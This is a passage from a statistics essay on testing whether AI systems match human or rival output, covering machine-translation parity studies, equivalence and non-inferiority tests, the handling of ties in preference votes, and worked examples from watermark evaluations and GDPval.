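The human translation led by 2.8 points on one half and trailed by 3.8 on the other, so the gaps nearly cancelled out. A user who wants to read Chinese news in English would care only about the first row.

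Toral and colleagues also compared their two professional translators with their three other raters, who were bilingual researchers in language processing. On the text originally written in Chinese, the professionals significantly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it higher, but not significantly, although they made more judgements (2,088 against 1,785). The professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). These results fit earlier findings that non-professionals are more lenient towards machine errors, but five raters are too few to show that the two groups differ in general.

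### The joint recommendations of 2020

The two teams combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They recommend that parity studies use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as accuracy, and use texts originally written in the source language. They also advise against heavily editing the human translation for fluency.

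The joint paper also counts errors directly. A bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. Microsoft's human translation had at least one error in 81 sentences, and Combo-6 had at least one in 118, a significant difference. The count is useful because it does not depend on overall impressions of quality, though it comes from a single person.

The advice about editing relies partly on another null result. The team ordered a second human translation, which the vendor had edited aggressively to produce fluent English. Professionals judging the accuracy of whole documents preferred this translation in 50% of cases and Combo-6 in 41%, a difference that was not significant. The team concluded that such editing can make human translations "indistinguishable" from machine output in accuracy.

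But when ties are excluded, raters chose the edited translation 55% of the time (interval roughly 48% to 62%). That range includes the 58% that had counted as a human win in the earlier comparison, so the data do not show that the edited translation had lost its advantage. In a direct comparison of the two human translations, raters preferred the original translation in 64% of documents and the edited one in 27%, which supports the narrower claim that the edited one was less accurate.

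In 2018, an English-to-Czech system significantly outscored the human translation at WMT. In 2019, WMT began using only original source texts and showing raters the surrounding document. Under these rules, the human translation was rated significantly better than the same system.

### How many texts the comparison needed

Graham and colleagues were the first to examine the statistical power of these studies. Hassan and colleagues had reported more than 1,800 ratings per system, but each translation was rated about nine times, so the ratings covered only 181 different sentences, 92 of them originally written in Chinese. Rating the same sentences more times could not make up for having so few of them.

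To work out how many texts such a comparison needs, the researchers described the difference between two systems as the probability that a translation from one scores lower than a translation from the other. A value of 0.50 means no difference. In Microsoft's data, the value for the human translation against one of the best systems was about 0.44 on text originally written in Chinese, meaning that the human translation scored lower 44% of the time. They then calculated the power of WMT's usual significance test:

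| Different texts rated | Power at 0.47 | Power at 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 8.1% | 19% |
| 110 | 12% | 34% |
| 385 | 30% | 82% |
| 880 | 59% | 99% |
| 1,485 | 81% | over 99% |

They included 55 because that was the number of documents in the study by Läubli and colleagues. At 0.47, a study of that size would detect the difference only 8.1% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it would report a difference between two equal systems. Rating whole documents exposes errors that raters can't see in single sentences, but documents take longer to rate, so a study with the same budget covers fewer of them and is more likely to find no significant difference.

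As a compromise, the team had raters score individual segments, usually single sentences, in their original order within the document. They used only text that was originally Chinese. The raters also scored each document as a whole, which allowed a direct comparison between a large sample and a small one:

| What raters scored | Different texts per system | Human translation | Combo-6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
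| Segments in context | about 900 | 80.3 | 76.5 | Human significantly better |
| Whole documents | about 110 | 78.9 | 76.0 | No significant difference |

The average gap looks smaller for documents, but the significance tests used scores adjusted for differences in how raters used the 0-to-100 scale. On the adjusted scores, the human translation led by 0.107 standard deviations for segments and 0.134 for documents. The document gap was slightly larger but still counted as a tie, so under Microsoft's definition, Combo-6 would have achieved parity in the document ratings and failed in the segment ratings.

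Graham and colleagues apply their own argument too generously when they call the tie between Combo-6 (76.5) and the post-edited translation (76.6) legitimate because the sample was large. The two did not differ significantly in the segment ratings, but with about 900 segments, the power to detect a difference of 0.47 was only around 60%. Even high power would not have justified calling the tie legitimate, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the adjusted scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the interval for the difference extends roughly 0.09 in either direction, not much less than the 0.107 that separated the human translation from Combo-6.

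Low power also does not invalidate the finding by Läubli and colleagues. It makes a tie weaker evidence that two systems are equal, but a valid test at the 5% level still finds a difference between equal systems only 5% of the time. Their small study was able to reach significance because the preference was large. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects, so the true preference may be weaker than 58% for accuracy or 69% for fluency. But the larger rerun, with different raters and a different rating method, also favoured the human translation.

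### Where leading systems stood in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 claim was wrong about Combo-6, but this does not show that later systems are worse than human translators. Graham and colleagues made the same point in 2019 about machine translation in general.

The 2025 WMT evaluation avoided many of the problems in the 2018 study. Professional annotators rated translations of documents originally written in the source language, and the organisers chose difficult texts where they had enough material (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For only six of the 15 language pairs was the human translation in the winning cluster, the group of top-scoring entries that the tests could not separate. For the other nine, at least one system was significantly better than the human translation. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which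 Google has since replaced with stronger models.

Unlike the 2018 claim, these nine results rest on significant differences, so low power cannot explain them. The other six are less clear, because an entry can be in the winning cluster by scoring highest or by scoring lower than the leader, but not significantly so.

Expert evaluations suggest that human translation lost its lead around 2024. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed WMT campaigns in which experts marked every error. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first for none of three, placing between second and ninth. The rankings use average scores, so the narrower gaps may not be statistically significant.

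The human translations also varied greatly in quality, with 19% to 87% of their segments containing at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A system that scores higher has outscored only the particular translations WMT obtained, and a more careful translator might have done better. Hassan and colleagues had already found such a difference in 2018, when WMT's original human translation scored 62.1 and the one they ordered scored 68.5.

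WMT (2026) states that its reference translations for 2026 are either machine output that people have post-edited or translations that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. Comparing a system with these references does not show how it compares with a person translating unaided. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks post-edited translations separately from those that people wrote from scratch. The post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. However, a language model assigned these ranks, and the paper suggests that the model may simply penalize translations less when they stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited ones tend to do.

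## Tests of equivalence and non-inferiority

Microsoft's definition of parity treated two translations as equal unless the data showed a difference, so having few ratings or careless raters made a finding of parity more likely. Equivalence tests reverse this burden of proof. The analyst assumes that the systems differ by at least the margin, and claims equivalence only if the data fit that assumption poorly.

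Suppose the company in the worked example sets its margin at 0.25 points in either direction, because a smaller average difference would not matter to its users. (A later section covers how to justify such a figure.) If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, as before, studies of various sizes would reach each conclusion this often:

| True difference | Prompts | "No significant difference" | Equivalence shown |
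|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 25 | 76% | never |
| −0.25 | 100 | 29% | 5% |
| −0.25 | 400 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0 | 25 | 95% | never |
| 0 | 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 0 | 400 | 95% | over 99% |

If the new system is worse by the full 0.25 points, about three in four studies with 25 prompts would still find no significant difference. An equivalence test would wrongly indicate equivalence at most 5% of the time, whatever the size of the study. This limit also means that a small study can't show equivalence even when the systems are identical.

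### The two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that it reaches the bloodstream to about the same extent as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the case for the method now called TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". It has two null hypotheses, one for each end of the margin. If m is the margin and the difference is the new system's score minus the old one's, they are:

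- the true difference is −m or lower, so the new system is worse by at least the margin
- the true difference is +m or higher, so the new system is better by at least the margin

Rejecting both leaves only differences smaller than the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, gives a test statistic for each:

t_lower = (observed difference + m) / SE

t_upper = (observed difference − m) / SE

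Each test is an ordinary t-test against a value other than zero. The margin can also be asymmetric around zero, for example −0.2 to +0.4, if a gain has to be larger than a loss to matter.

Papers often report a standard deviation for each system's scores but not for the paired differences, which the standard error requires. Lakens's formula for paired data supplies it, if the correlation r between the two sets of scores is known:

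SD of differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

If the two systems' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their differences also have a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the company's study.

With 100 prompts, the company observed a difference of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The lower statistic is (−0.10 + 0.25) / 0.10 = 1.5, and the upper one is (−0.10 − 0.25) / 0.10 = −3.5. At the 5% level, the lower statistic must be above 1.645 and the upper one below −1.645. These cut-offs come from the normal distribution, and small studies need cut-offs slightly further from zero. The company can reject a gain of 0.25 or more (p = 0.0002), but not a loss of 0.25 or more (p = 0.067), so it has not shown equivalence. Because both tests have to succeed, analysts usually report only the larger p-value, here 0.067.

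### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

The analyst can get the same answer from a confidence interval. The lower test succeeds when the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above −0.25, and the upper test succeeds when it is more than 1.645 standard errors below +0.25. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when an interval extending 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference lies entirely inside the margin. That interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it is a 90% confidence interval. The company's interval runs from −0.265 to +0.065, which goes just past −0.25, so TOST fails at the 5% level.

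Running two tests at 5% each creates at most a 5% risk of falsely claiming equivalence, not 10%. The true difference cannot be below −0.25 and above +0.25 at once, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. To claim equivalence falsely, the analyst must reject the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other test as well can only reduce the risk.

Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe how to construct 95% confidence sets that correspond to 5% equivalence tests. One such set is the 90% interval, extended where necessary to include zero. Because this set always includes zero, it can miss a negative true difference only by starting too high and a positive one only by ending too low, and in either case it does so 5% of the time.

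Some fields use a stricter standard. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), uses the 95% interval, which limits the risk of a false claim to 2.5%. A report of equivalence should therefore state the interval's confidence level as well as the margin.

### Why a non-significant result with high power is not enough

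Before TOST became standard, drug analysts often claimed equivalence if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that under this rule, greater precision can make equivalence harder to claim.

In his example, the margin is 20 units and two studies both observe a difference of 10. The first has a standard error of 6, so the difference is not significant and under the old rule the study shows equivalence. The second has a standard error of 2, so the difference is significant and under the old rule the study does not show equivalence. TOST reverses both conclusions, because the second study's 90% interval, about 6.4 to 13.6, is well inside the margin, while the first study's, about −0.9 to 20.9, extends just beyond it.

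The old rule also failed to control the risk of a false claim. That risk could reach 6% in a study where 12 participants each took both drugs, and 12% in one with about 100 participants.

Schuirmann also considered a test by Hauck and Anderson, which finds equivalence more often than TOST. He objected that it can do so however imprecise the study is. In a hypothetical study where the two one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, the data rule out neither end of the margin. Hauck and Anderson's p-value is the difference between these values, 0.04, so their test would still declare equivalence. TOST cannot declare equivalence when a study is too imprecise. With fewer than 44 prompts, for example, the company's 90% interval would have been wider than the whole range from −0.25 to +0.25.

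### The non-inferiority test

The company may not mind if the new system is much better. It then needs only the lower of the two tests, with the null hypothesis that the new system is worse by at least 0.25. If the analyst rejects this hypothesis, the new system is non-inferior, meaning that any loss is smaller than the margin.

With 100 prompts the result is the same as before, because the lower test failed (p = 0.067). The two procedures lead to different conclusions when the new system does well. If the company had observed +0.15 instead, the 90% interval would have been −0.01 to +0.31. The upper end exceeds +0.25, so the company could not claim equivalence, but it could claim non-inferiority.

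A non-inferior system can still be significantly worse than the old one. Suppose the company tests 400 prompts and again observes −0.10. The standard error is now 0.05, and the lower statistic is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0 (p = 0.001), so the new system is non-inferior. It is also significantly worse than the old one (p = 0.046). Both results can hold because non-inferiority allows a loss of up to 0.25, while the second test looks for any loss at all. If the company advertised only non-inferiority, it would omit the significant loss, which its customers might want to know about.

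The company must choose between the tests before it sees the data. If it switches from equivalence to non-inferiority after an unexpectedly large gain, readers cannot tell whether it would have overlooked a large loss in the same way.

### Four possible outcomes

A difference test and an equivalence test can each succeed or fail, so a study that runs both has four possible outcomes. Here they are for the company's margin of 0.25:

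| Prompts | Observed difference | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.05 | 0.32 | −0.13 to +0.03 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 400 | −0.10 | 0.046 | −0.18 to −0.02 | Significantly different, but equivalent |
| 400 | −0.20 | below 0.001 | −0.28 to −0.12 | Significantly different, equivalence not shown |
| 100 | −0.10 | 0.32 | −0.265 to +0.065 | Inconclusive |

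The first and last rows have the same p-value for a difference (p = 0.32), but only the first supports a claim of equivalence, so a reader cannot tell from that p-value alone whether a study supports equivalence.

The second row looks contradictory but is common in large studies. The new system is probably slightly worse, but by less than the company considers important.

In the third row, the new system is worse, and the loss may or may not exceed 0.25. To show that a loss is large enough to matter, the company would need an interval entirely below −0.25. Statisticians call this a minimum-effect test. If the true difference is exactly −0.25, both this test and the equivalence test can succeed only by mistake, however much data the company collects.

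The result in the last row shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends calling such a result inconclusive. It also advises against saying that even a successful equivalence test shows "no effect" or "similar" results, because a true difference smaller than the margin is still possible. A better summary would be that the company rejected differences of 0.25 points or more in either direction.

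The burden of proof lies with the person claiming equivalence, so a failed equivalence test alone doesn't show that people noticed a difference. In a study with 346 participants, Fazlija and colleagues tested six ways of altering images. To count as imperceptible, an alteration had to keep the average ratings of altered and original pictures within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six met this standard, which is enough to reject a claim that any of them has been shown to be imperceptible. To claim that people do perceive an alteration, a researcher also needs a significant difference. To claim that the difference exceeds the tolerance, the researcher needs a confidence interval entirely beyond 0.2 points.

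### How many prompts these tests need

The sample size for a non-inferiority test follows the same reasoning as the one for a difference test. The true difference has to be far enough above −m that 80% of studies will reject the lower null hypothesis:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × SD / (m + true difference))²

For equivalence, if the true difference is zero, a study can fail at either end of the margin. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, the analyst allows 10% at each end, which changes 0.842 to 1.282:

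n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × SD / m)²

If the true difference is well away from zero, nearly all failures happen at the nearer end. The calculation then goes back to 0.842 and uses the distance to that end. For the company, with a standard deviation of 1.0 and a margin of 0.25, the numbers of prompts are:

| Claim | True difference | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority | 0 | 99 | 126 |
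| Equivalence | 0 | 138 | 169 |
| Non-inferiority | −0.10 | 275 | 349 |
| Equivalence | −0.10 or +0.10 | 275 | 349 |

For comparison, an ordinary test needs 126 prompts to detect a difference of 0.25 with 80% power, so showing equivalence takes only slightly more data if the systems are identical. Systems rarely are identical, and a true difference of 0.10 doubles the number of prompts needed to show equivalence. A true difference of 0.20 raises it to about 2,470, because the true difference is then only 0.05 points from the edge of the margin. Lakens therefore warns against assuming a true difference of zero just because it gives a smaller sample. If the true difference is zero, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, just as halving the difference to be detected does in an ordinary test.

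These figures assume that each prompt provides one independent paired difference. When the same raters judge many prompts, the planner can work from the standard error instead. For 80% power to show equivalence between identical systems, the standard error must be no larger than the margin divided by 2.93, which here is 0.085. Under the rater and prompt variances used earlier, 10 raters who all judge the same 50 prompts give a standard error of 0.135, and so only about a 16% chance of showing equivalence if the systems are identical. Increasing the number of raters to 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.086, which is still slightly too large. With 50 raters who each judge 10 prompts of their own, it would be 0.067, which is small enough.

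### An example: readers' ratings of AI-generated news

Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, reported both one-sided tests for every outcome without a significant difference. In May 2024, they recruited 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of article. The first group read excerpts by journalists at the Swiss public broadcaster. The second read versions that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten from the full articles, and the third read articles that GPT-4 Turbo had written from only the headline and introduction.

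Each person read two excerpts of up to 150 words and rated them on 13 adjectives, from 1 to 5, before learning who or what had written them. After learning this, they answered two questions, one about reading on and one about reading AI-generated news in future. The researchers combined the adjective ratings into three scores. For example, they combined "biased", "fair" and "objective" into a credibility score.

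The margin was 0.20 points in either direction for every outcome. The table compares each AI condition with the human-written articles. The estimates, standard errors and p-values come from the paper, and the 90% intervals follow from them:

| Outcome | Articles | Estimate | SE | 90% interval | p, lower test | p, upper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | AI-assisted | −0.014 | 0.060 | −0.11 to +0.08 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
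| Credibility | AI-generated | −0.009 | 0.061 | −0.11 to +0.09 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Expertise | AI-assisted | +0.060 | 0.066 | −0.05 to +0.17 | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Expertise | AI-generated | +0.073 | 0.067 | −0.04 to +0.18 | below 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Readability | AI-assisted | 0.000 | 0.070 | −0.12 to +0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Readability | AI-generated | +0.048 | 0.072 | −0.07 to +0.17 | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
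| Future reading | AI-assisted | +0.010 | 0.124 | −0.19 to +0.21 | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| Future reading | AI-generated | +0.164 | 0.127 | −0.04 to +0.37 | 0.002 | 0.387 |

The credibility results are the clearest. For AI-generated articles, the tests reject both a loss and a gain of 0.20 or more, each with a small p-value. The difference was also not significant, so this is the first of the four outcomes.

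The expertise ratings of AI-generated articles also pass the equivalence test, but less clearly. The larger of the two p-values is 0.029, so they would fail under the European Medicines Agency's 2.5% standard. That p-value comes from the test of whether the AI articles are better than the human ones by more than the margin. A claim that the AI articles are not worse would therefore easily meet the stricter standard.

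The tests showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence in willingness to read AI-generated news in future. For the AI-assisted group, the estimated difference was almost zero (+0.010), but the 90% interval extended about 0.204 points in each direction, slightly more than the margin. The interval was this wide because people's answers to this question varied about twice as much as their quality scores, which made the standard error about twice as large. With this much variation, no estimate could have shown equivalence. Even if the groups' true averages were identical, the study would have needed more than three times as many participants for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

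After learning about the AI's role, people in the AI-assisted group were more willing to continue reading than those in the human-written group, by 0.57 points, and people in the AI-generated group were more willing by 0.70 points. Both 90% intervals lie entirely above the 0.20 margin. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that this greater willingness may reflect curiosity rather than approval.

The equivalence results for quality depend partly on how the analysis treats the articles. All of the excerpts came from only ten news stories. The researchers repeated their analysis with an adjustment for which pair of stories each person had read, and report that the conclusions did not change. That is true of the difference tests, but the estimate for the readability of AI-generated articles rose from 0.048 to 0.097, with a standard error of 0.073. An equivalence test on these adjusted figures is inconclusive,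 with an upper p-value of about 0.08. The uncertainty is again about whether the AI articles were noticeably more readable. The adjusted analysis still concerns only these ten stories, and does not include the extra uncertainty of generalising to other news.

Gilardi and colleagues write that readers rated the AI articles as equal in quality to human-written ones. More precisely, the average ratings of these excerpts differed by less than 0.20 points. The credibility results support this strongly, but the readability result for AI-generated articles supports it less well.

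### Bayesian alternatives

TOST limits how often researchers wrongly claim equivalence, but it does not give the probability that two systems are equivalent. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability if the analyst first specifies a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true difference was before the study. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards.

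One Bayesian method uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which serves as the equivalence margin. The analyst finds the interval of most plausible values of the difference between the systems that contains a chosen share of the posterior probability, often 95%. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the analyst accepts that the systems are practically equivalent.

With a flat prior and a 90% interval, this gives the same answer as TOST. The company's posterior interval after 100 prompts would again be −0.265 to +0.065, so it could not claim equivalence at the 5% level. But the same posterior gives a 93% probability that the true difference lies inside the margin.

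An informative prior can change the conclusion. Suppose the company has compared many earlier versions of its system and found that true differences are usually small, so it uses a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The posterior estimate moves from −0.10 to −0.08, and the 90% interval becomes −0.23 to +0.07. This interval lies inside the margin, so the same 100 prompts now support equivalence.

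This is reasonable if the earlier comparisons are a good guide to the new one, but it weakens the protection against false claims. If the new system were truly worse by 0.25, the procedure would wrongly accept equivalence in about 11% of studies, compared with 5% for TOST. The width of the interval is also set by convention. In his chapter, Lakens criticises the usual choices as lacking a solid justification and recommends that anyone who uses the method to make claims calculate the resulting error rates.

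Unlike an equivalence or non-inferiority test, a Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Usually the first is that the true difference is exactly zero, and the second is that it comes from a specified range of other values. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of zero difference means that the observed result was three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

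For the company, suppose the alternative hypothesis is a normal distribution of true differences with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the observed difference stays at −0.10 as the study grows, the methods give these results:

| Prompts | p-value for a difference | TOST, margin 0.25 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | Equivalence not shown | 3.2 in favour of zero |
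| 400 | 0.046 | Equivalent | 1.4 in favour of zero |
| 2,500 | below 0.001 | Equivalent | over 10,000 against zero |

With 100 prompts, the Bayes factor moderately favours no difference, while TOST is inconclusive. But with 2,500 prompts, the Bayes factor is overwhelmingly against no difference, while TOST clearly shows equivalence. These results are consistent because a difference of 0.10 is not zero but is smaller than the margin. The company wants to know whether the difference matters to users, so a Bayes factor that tests for a difference of exactly zero is a poor guide to its decision.

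The Bayes factor also depends on the alternative hypothesis. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.2 for the alternative would reduce the factor from 3.2 to 1.5, and a standard deviation of 1.0 would increase it to 6.1. An alternative that includes very large differences predicts small ones badly, which makes zero look better. An analyst can therefore get stronger apparent support for "no difference" by choosing an implausibly wide alternative.

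A Bayes factor can also use the margin, by comparing true differences inside it with those outside it. With the original standard deviation of 0.5, the results from the 100 prompts favour a difference inside the margin by about 26 to 1, much more strongly than they favoured a difference of exactly zero. This comparison addresses the company's question, but unlike TOST, it does not limit false claims to 5%.

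Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that assessing equivalence involves a decision as well as an inference, so the analysis should include the consequences of being wrong. In his example of a simple drug trial, this approach gives a substantially different result from the usual significance tests.

For example, with a flat prior, the company's 100 prompts give a probability of about 7% that the new system is worse by more than 0.25. Suppose the company saves a fixed amount by adopting the new system if it is not that much worse, and loses ten times that amount if it is. On average, the company would gain by adopting the new system now, even though it has not shown equivalence. The choice changes when the ratio is about 14 to 1, so if the loss were twenty times the saving, the company should keep the old system or collect more ratings.

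## Preference votes and ties

Instead of asking for scores, the company could have asked its raters to vote for the better response, with ties allowed. The equivalence and non-inferiority tests also work on votes, but the result depends on how the analyst counts the ties.

### The net win rate

Count each vote as +1 if the rater prefers the new system, −1 if the rater prefers the old one, and 0 for a tie. The average of these numbers is the net win rate:

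d = wins − losses

Both are shares of all votes, including ties. The average of the squared votes is wins + losses, because a tie contributes 0 and every other vote contributes 1. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of a single vote, and dividing by the number of independent votes gives the variance of the net win rate:

variance of d = (wins + losses − d²) / n

Suppose the new system gets 20% wins, 22% losses and 58% ties, so its net win rate is −2 percentage points. The variance of one vote is 0.42 − 0.0004 = 0.4196. If the company's margin is 5 points in either direction, the same percentages lead to different conclusions in studies of different sizes:

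| Independent votes | Standard error, in points | 90% interval | Larger TOST p-value | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 | −6.8 to +2.8 | 0.15 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −5.4 to +1.4 | 0.07 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | −4.4 to +0.4 | 0.02 | Shown |

In all three studies, the difference from zero is not significant. If these percentages were true, a study with 2,000 votes would have only about a two-in-three chance of showing equivalence, and it would take about 2,900 votes to raise that chance to 80%. As with scores, a study needs more votes if the same people judge many pairs or many people judge the same pair.

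### Dropping, splitting or counting the ties

Dropping ties leaves only the votes that express a preference. In the largest study, the new system wins 400 of the remaining 840, or 47.6%. Testing whether this differs from 50% gives almost the same p-value as testing whether the net win rate differs from zero, so dropping ties does little harm to an ordinary difference test. But the 47.6% doesn't show how often raters had a preference. A system with 1% wins, 3% losses and 96% ties has the same net win rate as the system in that study, −2 points, but loses three to one when ties are dropped. That ratio reflects only the few people who had a preference, so it is a poor guide to how much most users would lose.

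If ties are split evenly, the new system's score is its wins plus half the ties, which always equals 50% + d/2, here 49%. This score has half the range of the net win rate, so the margin must also be halved, from 5 points to 2.5. An analyst who keeps the 5-point margin will wrongly find equivalence with only 500 votes, because the 90% interval of 46.6% to 51.4% lies between 45% and 55%. Assigning each tie to one system by coin toss gives the same score on average, but the added noise makes the standard error about 54% larger in this example.

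The third treatment counts ties as evidence of equivalence. The net win rate already does this, because ties narrow the interval by increasing n without adding to wins + losses. If two systems are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 3,430 votes when there are no ties and about 1,440 when 58% of votes are ties. Counting ties this way is reasonable if the raters compared the responses carefully and found no reason to prefer either. But a tie can also mean that both responses were bad or that the rater was not paying attention.

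A high share of ties also changes what a fixed margin allows. With 58% ties, a net loss of 5 points means that 56% of the raters with a preference chose the old system. With 90% ties, the same loss means that 75% of them did. A report should therefore give the wins, losses and ties separately. (Even then, equal wins and losses may hide two groups of raters with opposite preferences.)

### Why "wins or ties" in half the cases is not parity

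Some evaluations add all the ties to the wins and treat a total of 50% as parity. Suppose a system has 15% wins, 35% ties and 50% losses. It wins or ties in 50% of cases, but its competitor wins or ties in 85%. Raters prefer the competitor more than three times as often, and the system's net win rate is −35 points.

The net win rate can be calculated from the "wins or ties" figure only if the share of ties is also known:

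d = 2 × (wins or ties) − 100% − ties

If a system wins or ties 50% of comparisons, it loses the other 50%, so its losses exceed its wins by exactly its share of ties. With 35% ties, it would need 67.5% wins or ties for its wins to equal its losses. When a report gives only the combined figure, readers can still calculate an upper limit on wins minus losses. A system below 50% is behind however many ties there were, but one above 50% may be ahead or behind.

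### TextSeal: a watermark tested for equivalence

*TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, aims to show that its watermark does not make a language model's answers worse. The model answered 6,000 questions with and without the watermark, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators compared each pair of answers without knowing which had the watermark. All had postgraduate education, native-level fluency and at least two years of experience. They could prefer either answer, call both equally good or call both equally bad, and the majority decided each result.

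The watermarked answer won 643 pairs and lost 620, and the other 4,737 were ties. This gives the net win rate of +0.38%, with a standard error of 0.59 points and a 90% interval of −0.6 to +1.4. The interval is well inside the 5-point margin, so the study showed equivalence overall. The results by language are less uniform (the intervals here follow from the published counts):

| Language | Wins | Losses | Ties | Net win rate | 90% interval | TOST p-value | Agreement between two annotators |
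|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 | −1.1% | −2.5 to +0.3 | below 0.001 | 67% |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 | +2.0% | −1.2 to +5.2 | 0.062 | 44% |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 | +1.0% | −1.1 to +3.1 | below 0.001 | 64% |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 | +0.2% | −2.0 to +2.4 | below 0.001 | 54% |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 | +1.3% | −1.4 to +4.0 | 0.013 | 37% |

Arabic failed the equivalence test because its interval extends just past +5, so annotators may prefer the watermarked answers by slightly more than the margin. The interval excludes a net loss of 5 points, so all five languages would have passed a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the watermark does harm.

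The 4,737 ties include three kinds of result. In 2,874 pairs, most annotators judged the two answers equally good, and in 1,157, most judged them equally bad. In the other 706, the three annotators all chose different options, which the researchers also counted as a tie. Leaving out the last two groups widens the overall interval only to about −0.9 to +2.0, so the main conclusion holds. But Japanese, with an interval of about −2.6 to +7.3, then fails along with Arabic.

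The paper describes agreement as high because at least two of the three annotators chose the same option for 88% of pairs. However, if three people chose at random among four options, at least two would match 62.5% of the time. In Japanese, two annotators agreed on 37% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. The judgements behind the overall finding of equivalence were more consistent in English and Chinese than in Arabic and Japanese.

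### SynthID-Text: a live test on user feedback

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google tested its watermark, SynthID-Text, on users of its Gemini chatbot. The company sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one. The researchers analysed about 20 million responses and measured quality by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers concluded that any difference in quality was negligible.

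They calculated both rates as shares of the feedback received, so the relevant sample size is the number of people who pressed a button, which their account of the test omits. If 1% of responses received feedback and 70% of it was positive, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. If only 0.1% received feedback, it would extend about 1.3 points. Either interval might be narrow enough, but the paper states no margin to compare it with. Users with no strong opinion probably pressed nothing, so the test in effect drops ties. No user saw the two versions side by side, although the test did measure reactions to real conversations.

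Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which raters saw watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, with or without ties. They did not test for equivalence, but the sample was large enough to do so. The variance of a single vote cannot exceed 1, so with 3,000 independent votes the standard error is at most 1.8 points. Any observed net win rate within 2 points of zero would have shown equivalence for a 5-point margin.

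There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small effect. Both watermarks influence which word the model picks, but averaged over their random keys, they don't change the probability of each next word.

### GDPval: comparing AI with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval measures how well AI models do the work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 220 tasks, each based on a professional's actual work. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts from the occupation compared each attempt with the professional's version. This gave 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

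In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), experts labelled the model's work "better", "as good as" or "worse than" a professional's without knowing which version came from AI. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers left the models' style unchanged. Claude often wrote in the first person, for example, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper called this "just over half", which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the later conference version. The net win rate is −4.8 percentage points minus the share of ties, so the experts preferred the professionals' work overall, however many ties there were. A conference poster for *GDPval* calls 50% wins plus ties the "parity line", but a model exactly on that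 line would still have more losses than wins unless there were no ties.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives clear wins as well as wins or ties, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

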